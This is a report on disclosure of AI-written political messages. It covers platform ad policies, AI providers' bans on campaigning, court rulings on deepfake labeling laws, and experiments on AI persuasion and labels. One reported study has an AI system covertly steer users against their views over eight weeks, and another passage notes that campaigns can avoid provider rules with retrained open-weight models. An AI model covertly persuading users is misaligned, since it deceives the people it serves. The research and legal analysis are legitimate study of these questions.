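Google's *Updates to Political content policy (September 2023)* (2023) limited the rule from the start to "image, video, and audio content". A search ad made up only of AI-written text therefore needs no AI declaration, even if it misquotes an opponent. The rule also excludes many local races, because Google defines US election ads as ads about federal, state and territorial candidates, officeholders, parties and ballot measures. An ad about a school board candidate would not normally qualify.

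Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account for breaking the policy. A campaign that gets its first warning six days before the vote could therefore keep its account through election day, although Google can still reject the ad. Google also reserves the right to give regulators information about the accounts and ads of advertisers who don't comply.

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* sets similar rules for Facebook and Instagram. Advertisers must disclose when they use another company's generative AI to make or edit a photorealistic image or video, or realistic audio, so that it shows something that did not happen. Meta adds this information to the ad and to its public archive. It rejects ads that lack a required disclosure and may penalize repeat offenders.

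Meta changed this policy in 2026. Since June 1, it has also used software to look for AI-made media in ads. When the software finds some, an "AI Info" label appears under "About this Ad", which viewers can open from a menu on the ad, so few people scrolling past are likely to see it. The same revision narrowed what advertisers must declare. The old wording covered realistic media "digitally created or altered" by any means, including fakes made by hand in a photo editor. The new wording appears to leave those out.

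TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections* policy bans paid political ads, including videos that campaigns pay creators to make. Candidates, parties and political action committees cannot buy ads of any kind. Ads on other subjects need a label if AI was used to generate or significantly change their images, video or audio, and TikTok can reject or restrict ads without one under its *Misleading and false content* policy.

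X sells political ads in the United States to advertisers it has certified. X's *Political Content* policy prohibits false or misleading content, such as wrong information about how to vote, but doesn't mention AI. It makes the advertiser solely responsible for any disclosure the law requires. If an advertiser breaks the policy, X can revoke its certification, halt its ads or suspend its account, according to X's *Political Ad Advertising Terms and Conditions*.

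| Platform | What must a political advertiser declare about AI? | Who applies the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Realistic synthetic images, video and audio | Google for some formats, the advertiser for others |
| Meta | Realistic images, video and audio made with third-party AI | Meta, after the advertiser declares it or software detects it |
| TikTok | Nothing, because it sells no political ads | Nobody |
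| X | Nothing beyond what the law requires | The advertiser |

The research group EU DisinfoLab (2023) found that platforms' misinformation policies often left out AI-generated text, and these ad policies still do. The gap matters less for ads than elsewhere, because ads leave a public record. Meta (2026) keeps political ads in its archive for seven years, with the payer's name, so an opponent can find a false claim and answer it. Whether a person or a model wrote them, Meta also refuses new political ads in the last week of a US campaign, when there may be no time to contest their claims.

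### Why Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU

Google and Meta both blamed the EU's political advertising regulation for their withdrawal. Google announced its decision in November 2024, almost a year before the rules applied in full. *An update on political advertising in the European Union* (Kroeber-Riel, 2024), by Google's head of European public policy, gave three reasons: the definition of political advertising was so broad that Google could not reliably identify the ads it covered, no reliable data covered every local and regional election in 27 countries, and key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline.

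Meta's ban took effect on October 6, 2025. Meta complained in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) of legal uncertainty and of limits on targeting that would make ads less relevant, and called the regulation "yet another threat to the principles of personalized advertising". This is partly a defense of Meta's business, since one of the regulation's main purposes was to restrict the use of personal data in political ads. Neither company cited AI labels as a reason for leaving.

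Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta’s Ban on Political Ads in Europe Unsettles Newsrooms* (2025) reported that the ban blocked ads from news outlets as well as campaigns. In a joint statement published by Liberties, civil society groups warned that Google's withdrawal would restrict people's access to diverse political debate.

European politicians can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free. A party that used to buy ads there can publish the same AI-written words as ordinary posts, without the "paid for by" line or the entry in Meta's ad archive. If a platform responds to strict ad rules by no longer selling political ads, voters can therefore end up with less information about who is behind a message.

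### Unpaid posts

Unpaid posts appear immediately, so disclosure depends mostly on the poster or on software that detects AI content. Meta requires people to label unpaid posts that contain photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio made or altered digitally. It may penalize those who don't, and it adds labels itself when it detects that an AI tool generated the content. TikTok also requires labels on realistic AI content. Before Israel's October 2026 election, The Jerusalem Post reported that TikTok would remove fabricated content that could mislead voters, even if it was labeled.

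X added an optional "Made with AI" label in March 2026, according to Roboin's *X adds AI labels and paid partnership labels to enhance content transparency* (2026). That month it introduced its first mandatory AI disclosure, which applies to videos of armed conflict by creators who share in X's advertising revenue and does not cover campaign posts. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reported that a creator loses 90 days of revenue sharing for a first violation.

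X's general ban on deception covers some written messages that its AI labels do not. X's *Authenticity* (2025) policy prohibits fake personas that deceive people, including accounts with AI-generated profile photos. Unlike California's bot law, this rule would probably cover a chatbot that poses as a volunteer but gives accurate answers. X also prohibits nearly identical posts and bulk unsolicited replies and direct messages. Using a model to reword each post can get around the ban on duplicates, but not the ban on bulk messages.

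### Do the platforms apply their labels?

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, doubts that Meta's AI labels work well. The board cited reports that Meta labels only some of the content made with its own AI tools (Oversight Board, 2026). This content should be the easiest to label, because Meta can attach provenance data when it creates the file. The board also criticized Meta for relying on users' disclosures and on referrals to its policy staff to label AI video, because it considered these methods inadequate for the amount of such content. The board did not measure how often labels were missing.

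In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it was artificial. The file contained standard provenance data that the platforms could have read. A test with one video cannot show how often each platform fails to label AI-generated videos, but it shows that including this data does not guarantee a label.

Tests of ad review have found mistakes as well. In 2024 the watchdog group Global Witness submitted ads containing election disinformation to several platforms, and TikTok approved four despite its ban on political ads, Fortune (2024) reported. TikTok said the ads had passed only the first stage of moderation and never ran. Global Witness withdrew its test before it was clear whether a later check would have stopped them. The test covered banned ads rather than AI labels, so it does not show how often labels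 are missing either.

### Text messages and the phone carriers

Campaign emails and text messages don't go through any platform's ad review, though phone carriers do some checking of texts. US carriers require organizations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers to register through The Campaign Registry, an industry database, and can block texts from those that don't. To register, a sender must identify itself, describe the purpose of its messages and provide samples. Political groups generally also verify their identity through a nonprofit called Campaign Verify. Under industry guidelines, senders should get the recipient's consent and offer a way to opt out.

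Registration helps carriers trace a sender, but it was built to deal with spam and impostors, not to establish who wrote a message. It also suits prewritten messages better than chatbots, because a campaign can submit its opening text as a sample but not the replies a model has not yet written.

### What OpenAI forbids

OpenAI's usage policies ban political campaigning. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a guide on the company's help site, defines this as creating or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It lists emails, texts, social media posts and public-facing chatbots as forms of this messaging. The ban applies to all users, including supporters with no official role. OpenAI says the ban is meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

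Campaigns can still use ChatGPT for internal memos, research and data analysis, and to draft speeches, scripts and talking points for a person to deliver. But an aide may not have ChatGPT turn a speech into 50 fundraising emails for different kinds of donor. OpenAI bans such tailored messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, human review can exempt a published text from the labelling requirement.

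It is less clear whether an aide may draft one email with ChatGPT and send it to the whole mailing list. The guide lists campaign emails as a prohibited use, but it also tells campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that creates messages at scale or automates their distribution. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists "everyday writing" among the permitted tasks. The ban probably covers the email, since a mass mailing is campaign messaging at scale.

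The candidates who reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions did not necessarily break these rules, which allow internal work. But campaigns that write mass emails with AI are probably violating OpenAI's terms unless they use another company's model.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic used to have a similar ban. During the 2024 election, it did not allow Claude to be used to promote a candidate or for "soliciting votes or financial contributions" (Anthropic, 2024). A new policy took effect on September 15, 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). According to Neowin, it replaced the blanket ban on political content with restrictions on deceptive or disruptive uses. An honest fundraising email written by Claude no longer seems to violate the policy just by asking for money, though a fake endorsement still would.

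Google's general policy for its generative AI, as revised in December 2024, did not ban campaign writing as such. It prohibited making deceptive claims about democratic processes and presenting AI output as solely human work in order to deceive. The second prohibition comes closer to a disclosure rule than OpenAI's ban, but it applies only when someone falsely claims that the work is solely human. A campaign that sends an AI-written letter over the candidate's signature without saying who drafted it arguably makes no such claim.

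### Enforcement and refusals

In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the Democratic presidential candidate Dean Phillips. A super PAC supporting Phillips had commissioned it. The bot disclosed that it was AI, but it still broke OpenAI's rules, which banned campaigning and impersonating people without their consent.

A fundraising email is much harder for OpenAI to find than a public chatbot, because the company can see a request for a draft but usually not how many people will receive it. OpenAI says it monitors use and restricts or closes accounts that break its rules. It has relied more heavily on these measures since April 2025, when it stopped testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported for Fortune.

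Models can also refuse a request, but they don't always do so consistently. The Washington Post found that ChatGPT first wrote fundraising texts and later refused to. According to AI Productivity, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 election-related prompts in a test, and Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them. In longer conversations that simulated coordinated influence operations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90% of the time.

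Those scores are weak evidence of how Claude handles ordinary campaign mail. Under Anthropic's current policy, a model behaves appropriately when it helps with an honest appeal and refuses a fake testimonial, so a perfect score does not mean that Claude turns campaigns away. Anthropic found that fewer than 1% of Claude.ai conversations in 2024 touched on elections, and that a small proportion of those broke its rules. These data are also limited, because they cover only Anthropic's own website and app, not the products that other companies build on its models and sell to campaigns.

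### Open-weight models

A campaign can avoid these policies by using an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers produced by training a model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers. OpenAI can refuse a request or close an account because every ChatGPT conversation passes through its servers. The developer of a downloaded model never sees the requests, so it can't block them or cut off the user.

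The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse some requests, but users can retrain it to comply. The developer can also put conditions in the license, but it would have to learn of a violation from outside sources before it could sue. If a campaign rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company's terms apply, though the campaign can look for a host with looser terms. A disclosure law that applies to the campaign would cover its messages whichever model it used.

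## Can the government compel an AI-use label under the First Amendment?

A state probably could not require an AI-use label on every campaign message that a language model drafted, though no court appears to have ruled on such a requirement for text. Federal judges have ruled against deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, partly because of the labels those laws required. But the Supreme Court has allowed "paid for by" lines on political ads for decades. Much depends on whether judges see an AI-use label as a similar disclosure or as a statement the government forces a speaker to make.

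### Strict and exacting scrutiny

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop people from speaking or to make them speak. Courts mainly use two tests for election laws that do either.

Content-based laws, which single out speech because of its topic or message, are normally subject to strict scrutiny. The government must prove that such a law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Election disclosure rules are subject to exacting scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a rule is substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it. A rule can pass this test even if a less restrictive option exists.

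Whether a court applies strict or exacting scrutiny often decides whether a labeling law survives. For example, a state might require a label on AI-written emails when it could have taught voters to check campaign claims instead. Under strict scrutiny, the state has to prove that teaching voters would not work well enough. States rarely have such evidence, so most laws fail the test. Under exacting scrutiny, the state can keep a modest label even if teaching might also have worked.

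### The precedents on each side

Supporters of labels rely on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that made candidates and political committees report their donors. The Court reasoned in part that donors' names tell voters whose interests a candidate is likely to serve. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Court freed corporations to spend on elections, but eight of the nine justices upheld sponsor disclaimers on ads for a film attacking Hillary Clinton. They reasoned that a disclaimer doesn't prevent anyone from speaking and helps voters judge what they hear.

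Opponents of mandatory labels rely on *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100. The Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature, reasoning that an author's name is part of a leaflet's content and that the author may choose to leave it out. The decision most helps individuals like McIntyre, since the Court has upheld disclosure rules for committees and for corporations that buy ads.

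*United States v. Alvarez* (2012) concerned a man who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. The Court struck down the law that made his lie a crime, and six justices agreed that a statement does not lose all protection just because it is false. The lead opinion suggested that the government could publish a database of real medal winners instead. Challengers to deepfake laws similarly argue that fact-checking could be used instead of those laws.

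In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court ruled against a California law requiring notices at pregnancy centers that oppose abortion. Unlicensed centers had to say in their ads that they had no medical license, so a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. Under the ruling, a required notice can burden speech too much even if it is true.

Both sides can use *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Court struck down California's requirement that charities disclose their major donors to the state. California collected this information from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used it to investigate fraud. The Court held that even exacting scrutiny requires narrow tailoring. Three of the six justices in the majority would not commit to exacting scrutiny, so some might want a stricter test for other disclosure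 rules too.

### California's AB 2839 and the parody label

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a video in which an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labeled it a parody. California Governor Newsom denounced it, and Kohls sued in September, minutes after Newsom signed AB 2839. The law covered deceptive audio and visual media that was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome, and it allowed satire only with a label.

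Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law that October. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California (2024) reasoned that counter speech (replies and corrections) was a less restrictive alternative. The court's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) made the block permanent. Mendez applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out election speech, penalized damaging fakes but not flattering ones, and set easier rules for candidates who faked themselves than for other people.

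Mendez agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections, and cited the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire. But he found that the state had not shown that fact-checking, public education or existing laws, such as those on defamation, would fail. He also found the standard of likely harm too vague. For example, a fake clip of a candidate promising open borders might win over some voters and repel others. When Mendez asked whether the law covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position.

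California argued that the satire label was an election disclosure and deserved the less demanding test. Mendez disagreed for two reasons. First, he said that a compelled statement interferes more with creative work such as satire than with a campaign finance notice. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and the required type was so large that the label could fill the screen. Second, he said that strict scrutiny applies even to pure transparency rules if they compel noncommercial speech. He relied on *NIFLA* and on a 2024 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with X over California's demand for reports on content moderation.

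The first reason does not apply to an ordinary fundraising email, which contains no joke that a label could spoil. The second would apply, but it is hard to reconcile with *Citizens United*. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit itself applied exacting scrutiny to a San Francisco rule requiring political ads to name the donors behind a committee's main donors, and declined to block it. Mendez's ruling is therefore weaker evidence against a short label on committees' ads than its broad wording suggests.

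California also offered to drop the type-size rule and keep the rest of the satire label. Mendez refused, partly because the state would then require labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes. A legislature that narrows a label requirement to spare some speakers can therefore be faulted for leaving out the most harmful speech.

California's pending appeal concerns AB 2655. AB 502 has since replaced AB 2839's rules and addresses Judge Mendez's objections to requiring labels on obvious satire and letting any recipient sue. The new law still singles out election content, so a judge who followed his reasoning would apply strict scrutiny.

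### AB 2655 and platform immunity

AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and to give Californians a way to report it. X, the video site Rumble, and several creators challenged the law. In its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California relied on Section 230, the liability shield for online services, and did not decide whether AB 2655 violates the First Amendment.

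Section 230 blocks a state-law claim if three conditions hold:

1. The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service, such as a website.
2. The claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the content.
3. Someone else supplied the content.

Only the second condition is in dispute on appeal, according to the *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom filed for several of the challengers. Mendez held that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, and that adding a label resembles editing. The reporting duty also failed, because it served the removal and labeling duties.

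The brief also describes the practical burden. Rumble receives about 12,000 hours of new video a day and checks it by hand. To apply the law, its staff would have had to find out whether a candidate had really said something, often within 36 hours. At least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 cycle. Rumble could face lawsuits for leaving up a deepfake but no penalty for removing a genuine video, so it had a reason to remove anything doubtful.

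California argues on appeal that Section 230 does not stop states from requiring platforms to remove certain content, according to MediaPost's *California To Court*. Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, replies that the law interferes with platforms' editorial work and says eleven outside briefs support the challengers. Both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The appeal still appears to be pending as of December.

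California has agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, but Alliance Defending Freedom notes that this agreement ends if the Ninth Circuit overturns the Section 230 judgment. The creators' free speech claims, which Mendez never decided, would then matter again.

Section 230 would not protect a campaign that posts its own AI-written text, because nobody else supplied the content. A state that wants labels on such text can therefore avoid Section 230 immunity by requiring campaigns, rather than platforms, to add them, but the requirement would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

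### Hawaii's Act 191

Hawaii's law applied from February of each election year until the general election. It prohibited distributing "materially deceptive media" in reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. A first offense was normally a petty misdemeanor. A label made the media lawful, but on an image or video it had to be at least as large as any other text. Anyone who made a fake from existing footage also had to cite the original.

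The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Dawn O'Brien, who posts about Hawaii politics, sued before the state had enforced the law against them. O'Brien wanted to share AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs, one reading "Satire and parody require labels." On January 30, 2026, three days before the law was due to apply again, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing it.

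In the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Park accepted that the state had a compelling interest in election integrity. But experts for both sides thought better media literacy would help people spot deepfakes. The state's expert objected mainly that education would take more resources than a ban, and Park answered that a state may not restrict speech just because doing so is more efficient. Hawaii also had laws on defamation and on false information about voting, and offered no evidence that they were inadequate.

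Park held that the label altered the speakers' message, and quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke. The law's breadth also counted against it, as the state's lawyer conceded that the law could apply to a direct message that only one person saw. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomed the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

Act 191 defined its subject as "any information, including any video, image, or audio", which might have covered a forged written statement. Park did not have to decide whether it did, since the plaintiffs' examples were mostly altered images. Their expert argued that written misinformation can also be convincing, memorable and quick to spread. Legislators could take this as a reason to add text to deepfake laws, but that would restrict far more speech.

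The injunction was still in place in August 2026, by which time Hawaii had passed its newer law based on the subject's consent.

### The challenges to Minnesota's ban

Minnesota's ban on deepfakes has survived so far, but no court has upheld it on the merits. Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his Harris video, asked for an injunction in 2024. The trial court refused, and on February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit agreed.

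Kohls lacked standing, the right to bring the case, because the ban did not cover his video. He had labeled it "PARODY" and added a notice that the sounds or visuals were edited or digitally generated (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Franson had standing because she had shared a copy without either warning. But she had waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, which undercut her claim of urgency (Bloomberg Law, *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026).

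The Eighth Circuit read Minnesota's definition of a deepfake to exclude Kohls's video because it was labeled a parody, even though the law has no exception for labeled deepfakes. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026), which represents Kohls, objects that the statutory test depends only on how realistic a video is, and that the word "parody" was in the title, not in the video. If the court's reading stands, satirists in Minnesota have a strong reason to label their work even though no rule requires it. In March 2026, the institute asked the full court to rehear the case.

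X filed its own suit against the law. The judge paused X's constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal proceeded, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025 she ruled that X lacked standing on its Section 230 claim. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* explains that X had not shown it was likely to share deepfakes knowingly and with the intent the ban requires.

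The law can still be enforced while the litigation continues. If a court reaches the merits, the challengers can cite as precedent *281 Care Committee v. Arneson* (2014), in which the Eighth Circuit struck down a Minnesota law against false statements about ballot measures.

### The case against a label on AI-written text

Suppose a state requires the words "AI-generated text" on any campaign message that a model substantially drafted. A candidate uses Claude to write an entirely accurate email about bus fares, checks it and sends it to 20,000 voters.

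The candidate's lawyer would argue that the state is making the candidate announce which writing tool she used. Campaigns don't have to disclose their speechwriters, and *McIntyre* treats decisions about what to leave out of a message as part of free speech. A judge would apply strict scrutiny if she accepted that the label is a compelled statement like the notices in *NIFLA*, rather than a disclosure like the ones in *Buckley*.

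The label requirement could fail even under exacting scrutiny. Voters can learn from a donor's name whom a candidate may feel obliged to help, but drafting an email with Claude creates no such obligation. The state would also have trouble identifying an important interest. In the California and Hawaii cases, the judges accepted that voters need protection from confusion about what candidates said or did. The bus fare email creates no such confusion. A label requirement for honest text could therefore fail the important-interest requirement, which the deepfake laws met.

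A lawyer challenging the label would add that it burdens a truthful argument, because readers may take the label as a warning and stop reading. This claim needs evidence that readers react that way, but the rest of the case against the label does not depend on it.

### The case for the label

The state would reply that adding a true three-word label changes nothing else in the email. The candidate can still say whatever she likes about bus fares, just as she can with a "paid for by" line. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements because disclaimers help voters judge what they hear, and some voters may want to know that AI wrote the message.

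This reply works only if a judge accepts its weakest premise, that authorship by a model is information about the source of a message. The disclaimers in *Citizens United* identified the speaker, and here the speaker is the candidate, whether she, an aide or Claude wrote the draft. The state must also show that voters find the information useful and do not mistake the label for a finding that the email is false.

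The state has a better argument for requiring a label on text that nobody on the campaign read. Voters who receive a signed letter may reasonably assume that someone responsible for the campaign approved its claims. If the campaign sent 20,000 different AI-written letters without review, that assumption is wrong, and a label would correct it. A rule limited to unreviewed text would also be easier to defend as narrowly tailored than one that also covers reviewed text, such as the email about bus fares.

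Courts sometimes let states compel factual disclosures from businesses. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a trial court refused to block a California law that makes AI companies disclose what is in their training data. The Ninth Circuit has let California require companies to report some of their greenhouse gas emissions while blocking other parts of its climate disclosure rules, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. These cases offer limited help to a state that wants to require labels on political speech, which has stronger protection.

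On balance, the case against the label is stronger for messages that a person has checked. The state has a real interest in informing voters, but it can give little reason why the use of AI matters when the campaign takes responsibility for every word.

### Why a chatbot rule is easier to defend

*Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988) is a closer precedent for identity disclosure. The Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina rule that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors how much of the money they had raised went to charity, but it said the state could require fundraisers to disclose that they were professionals. A chatbot that opens with "I'm an AI system working for Maria Lopez" similarly discloses who is doing the asking.

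The usual less restrictive alternatives also work poorly here. Mendez and Park both relied on counter speech, but it does little when opponents and fact-checkers never see the private conversation. Public education might make voters more suspicious of texts in general, but it would not tell them whether a particular "Katie" is a person.

A campaign could still argue that a bot's accurate answers are fully protected and that voters can ask whether they are talking to a machine. The second argument is weak if the bot is allowed to lie in response. A requirement to give a short notice at the start of the conversation would probably survive exacting scrutiny and might survive strict scrutiny, although no court appears to have ruled on such a requirement for campaign chatbots.

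### What drafting changes could fix

Legislators can avoid many of the features that hurt the California and Hawaii laws. The table lists the difficulties that would remain if they did so in a law requiring labels on AI-written text.

| Feature that hurt deepfake laws | Possible change | Difficulty that remains for text |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties only for content that harms a candidate | Require the same label on friendly and hostile messages | A rule for campaign messages alone is still content-based |
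| Very large labels | Ask for one short line in ordinary type | Even a short line takes up space in a text message |
| Labels on satire | Exempt obvious satire | Most campaign emails are not satire, so this helps little |
| Lawsuits by anyone who received the content | Let only a regulator or an injured candidate sue | An honest email injures no candidate |
| Vague standards of likely harm | Use a trigger that the sender can check | "Substantially drafted by AI" is also vague |
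| No proof that milder measures would fail | Gather evidence before passing the law | The state must first identify a harm that honest text causes |

Legislators could also limit the label to registered political committees, as California does in AB 2355, a law that none of these rulings concerned. This limit would spare private citizens like McIntyre and bring the rule closer to the disclosure laws that the Supreme Court has upheld. Mendez objected to AB 2839's different rules for different speakers, but committees already have disclosure duties that other people don't. The limit would also exempt a volunteer who posts AI-written messages all day in a personal capacity, and a challenger could then argue that the label misses much of the text that worried legislators.

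## What do labels do to voters?

In experiments so far, telling people that AI wrote a political message has made little difference to how much it persuades them. But an AI-use label can make a text seem less accurate, and labels on video ads have made viewers think worse of the candidate behind the ad. Persuasion did fall sharply when people were told what a campaign had instructed a chatbot to persuade them of. This evidence bears on the legal argument that readers would take a label as a warning.

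### How persuasive is AI-written text?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence, from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The researchers told the models which side to argue for, and the experiments covered 707 issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people's views by about 9 points compared with a control group.

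Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. A conversation was 41% (2.9 points) more persuasive than the message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% (3.6 points) more persuasive when GPT-4.5 did. This implies that the message alone moved people about 7 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants had kept 36% to 42% of the original change.

Tailoring messages to participants, using information such as their existing views, age or party, raised persuasion by less than half a point on average. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence helped more, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. But under the facts-and-evidence instruction, only 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

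A campaign that cannot use ChatGPT for mass messaging need not lose much persuasive power. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open-weight model, Llama-3.1-8B, write at least 12 drafts of each reply, and a second model chose the most persuasive one. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a 2025 *Nature* paper by Lin and colleagues, as further evidence that a short conversation with a chatbot can change political attitudes. By June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had reported that models could beat skilled human persuaders.

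### From surveys to real campaigns

Researchers pay the people in these surveys to read a message or discuss an issue, but outside a survey, voters can delete a text or change the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tried to measure what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose AI assistant and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it. The participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week but could talk about anything.

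For eight weeks, one group used an assistant that argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary assistant. A third group also used the ordinary assistant, then had one openly persuasive chat about basic income in the final survey.

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). The single chat moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues calculated that in a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the chat would have shifted the result by 21 percentage points. The covert persuasion would have shifted it by 1 point, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

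The covert arguments had few chances to persuade people. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people in that group, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. When it did come up, the assistant typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open chat. People in the covert group were also slightly more likely to think the assistant was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to recommend it.

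A campaign's texting bot can bring up the election itself, but it needs voters to reply. The bot that texted Wisconsin voters in 2026 had conversations with about one in a hundred of them. If those 10,000 conversations had been as effective as the survey chat about basic income, the bot would have won roughly 2,100 votes from more than a million people. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election. The real number is therefore probably far lower, though a few hundred votes can still decide a close race.

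The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* likewise argues that people overestimated the effect of generative AI on the 2024 elections, partly because campaigns struggle to reach the voters they want and because tailoring messages with AI has limited effects. The same obstacles limit what a label could achieve, since a label can prevent little persuasion if the message would have changed few minds anyway.

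### Labels on written messages

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a label on text in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. In July 2024 they asked 1,601 Americans to read a message that GPT-4o had written in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Everyone assigned to the same policy read the same message. The researchers told a third of the participants that an expert AI model had written it, told another third that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

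The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a margin of error from a 1.7-point reduction in persuasion to a 2-point increase. A label might therefore weaken a message slightly, but it is very unlikely to cancel most of its effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

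Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so these results are not due to people overlooking or doubting the label. In the group without a label, 39% thought that a person had written the message, 31% thought that AI had, and the rest were unsure. Many readers therefore learned from the label that AI had written the message, but knowing this did not change how they responded to the argument.

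Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that people had not thought much about, to give the messages a good chance to persuade. But the messages did not come from a candidate or ask for money, and the label "expert AI model" is more flattering than "AI-generated". Older participants were an exception to the general pattern. They responded less well, by about 3 points, to a message credited to AI than to one credited to a human expert. That could matter to a campaign that raises much of its money from retired people.

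A British experiment found that an AI label affected how readers judged an article about universal basic income, but not what they thought of the policy. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, showed 3,861 adults the article on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." The researchers drew participants at random from British addresses, so the sample represents the public better than the volunteer panels in most of these studies.

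The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and readers' interest in learning more about basic income by 0.10 points on a four-point scale. It had no significant effect on support for the policy or on general worry about misinformation. Perceived accuracy fell by about the same amount whether the article argued for the policy or gave both sides.

Wang and colleagues also had half the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI. The label lowered perceived accuracy less in this group, which suggests that part of the reaction came from unfamiliarity. When the experiment took place in mid-2024, only 7% of people in the UK used ChatGPT every week. The same label might reduce a text's credibility less today.

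The two studies had different results on perceived accuracy, for several possible reasons. The British sample was more than twice as large, so it could reveal smaller effects. Readers may also be more put off to learn that ChatGPT wrote an apparent BBC story than that an "expert AI model" wrote a policy argument. The British article also included a picture, which the label covered along with the text. Neither study found that labels significantly changed support for the policy, which is the outcome most relevant to persuasion.

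Some earlier research seems to contradict them. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the literature, people often find a text less persuasive when it is credited to AI than when it is credited to a person. But a disclosure law would leave human-written emails unlabeled, so the better comparison is between an AI label and no label. The survey also describes an experiment in which revealing whether a person or AI made each advertisement improved people's opinion of the human-made ones. Some of the apparent penalty for AI may therefore come from people rating a text more highly when they are told a human wrote it.

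### Telling people about a chatbot's purpose

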